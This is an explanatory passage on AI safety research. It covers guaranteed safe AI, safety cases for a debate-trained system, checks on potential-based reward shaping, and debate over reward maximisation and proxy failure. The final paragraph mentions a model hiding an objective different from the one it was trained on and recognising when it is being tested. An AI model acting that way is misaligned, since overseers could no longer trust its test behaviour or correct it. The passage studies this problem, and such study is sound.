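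In 2024, David Dalrymple, Skalse and others proposed guaranteed safe AI, which would rely less on training. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The verifier checks the system or its proposed actions directly, so the result doesn't depend on whether training found an optimal policy or what goals the network learned. The specification can also be less demanding than a reward function, because it only has to exclude unacceptable outcomes, not rank all policies.

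A safety proof is only as reliable as its world model. In the two-square corridor, a program can easily prove that an agent reaches the goal, but the proof assumes that moves never fail. A robot on a slippery floor could satisfy the same proof and still not arrive. Critics such as Andrew Dickson argue that nobody can model people, biology or the physical world precisely enough to prove that a powerful AI system is safe in those domains. Supporters can include uncertainty in the model and accept a probability instead of certainty, but someone still has to justify the probabilities. Such proofs look most promising for software and other narrow systems where engineers can write down nearly everything that matters.

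A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. High-risk industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases, and in September 2026 OpenAI published a proposal about them for frontier AI training. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a system trained through debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's answers before a judge. It depends on four claims: that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies being mostly honest, that the system will stay honest once in use, and that its use can tolerate some errors.

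The first three claims closely match assumptions people make when they apply reward theorems, namely that training succeeds, that the reward captures what people want, and that behaviour carries over to new situations. A safety case requires developers to state each assumption and give evidence for it, which may be a proof for one and a measurement for another. The fourth claim limits how much depends on the other three.

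Potential-based shaping would be an easy part of such a case. A program can add up the discounted shaping rewards in each finished training episode and check that the total is −Φ(x₀). This would catch a wrong discount factor or a nonzero final potential, the mistake behind several published claims of invariance. It would be hard to show that the agent's behaviour outside training doesn't depend on how shaping guided it during training.

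### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether advanced agents will come close to maximising reward. If they do, an imperfect reward function is a central danger and Skalse's theorems describe it directly. If they mostly act on dispositions that training happened to strengthen, Turner's questions come first. But the same AI system can contain both a reward-maximising process and a model that acts on learned dispositions. A program that asks a language model for a hundred answers and returns the highest-scoring one maximises the score over those answers, so theorems about flawed proxies apply to that selection step whatever the model itself is inclined to do.

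Researchers also disagree about how far idealised limits can guide practice. Ngo has argued that they should worry less about the most extreme ways to satisfy an objective, because agents won't encounter them in training, and more about which ways of thinking the objective encourages. The experiments on over-optimisation partly support this, because problems appeared long before agents reached any extreme. A theorem can show that a proxy will eventually fail, but developers need measurements to find out when. Even methods that preserved the optimal policies in theory sometimes prevented agents from learning anything useful in practice.

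The most important disagreement for Skalse's programme is over whether anyone can verify the assumptions in a trained network. Developers can inspect a shaping formula, a discount factor or a log of rewards, but they can't yet inspect an agent's goal in the same way. AISI knows of no earlier work on whether researchers can define a measurable sign that a model is hiding an objective different from the one it was trained on. Without such a measure, researchers have to base assumptions about a model's goal largely on its behaviour in tests, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.
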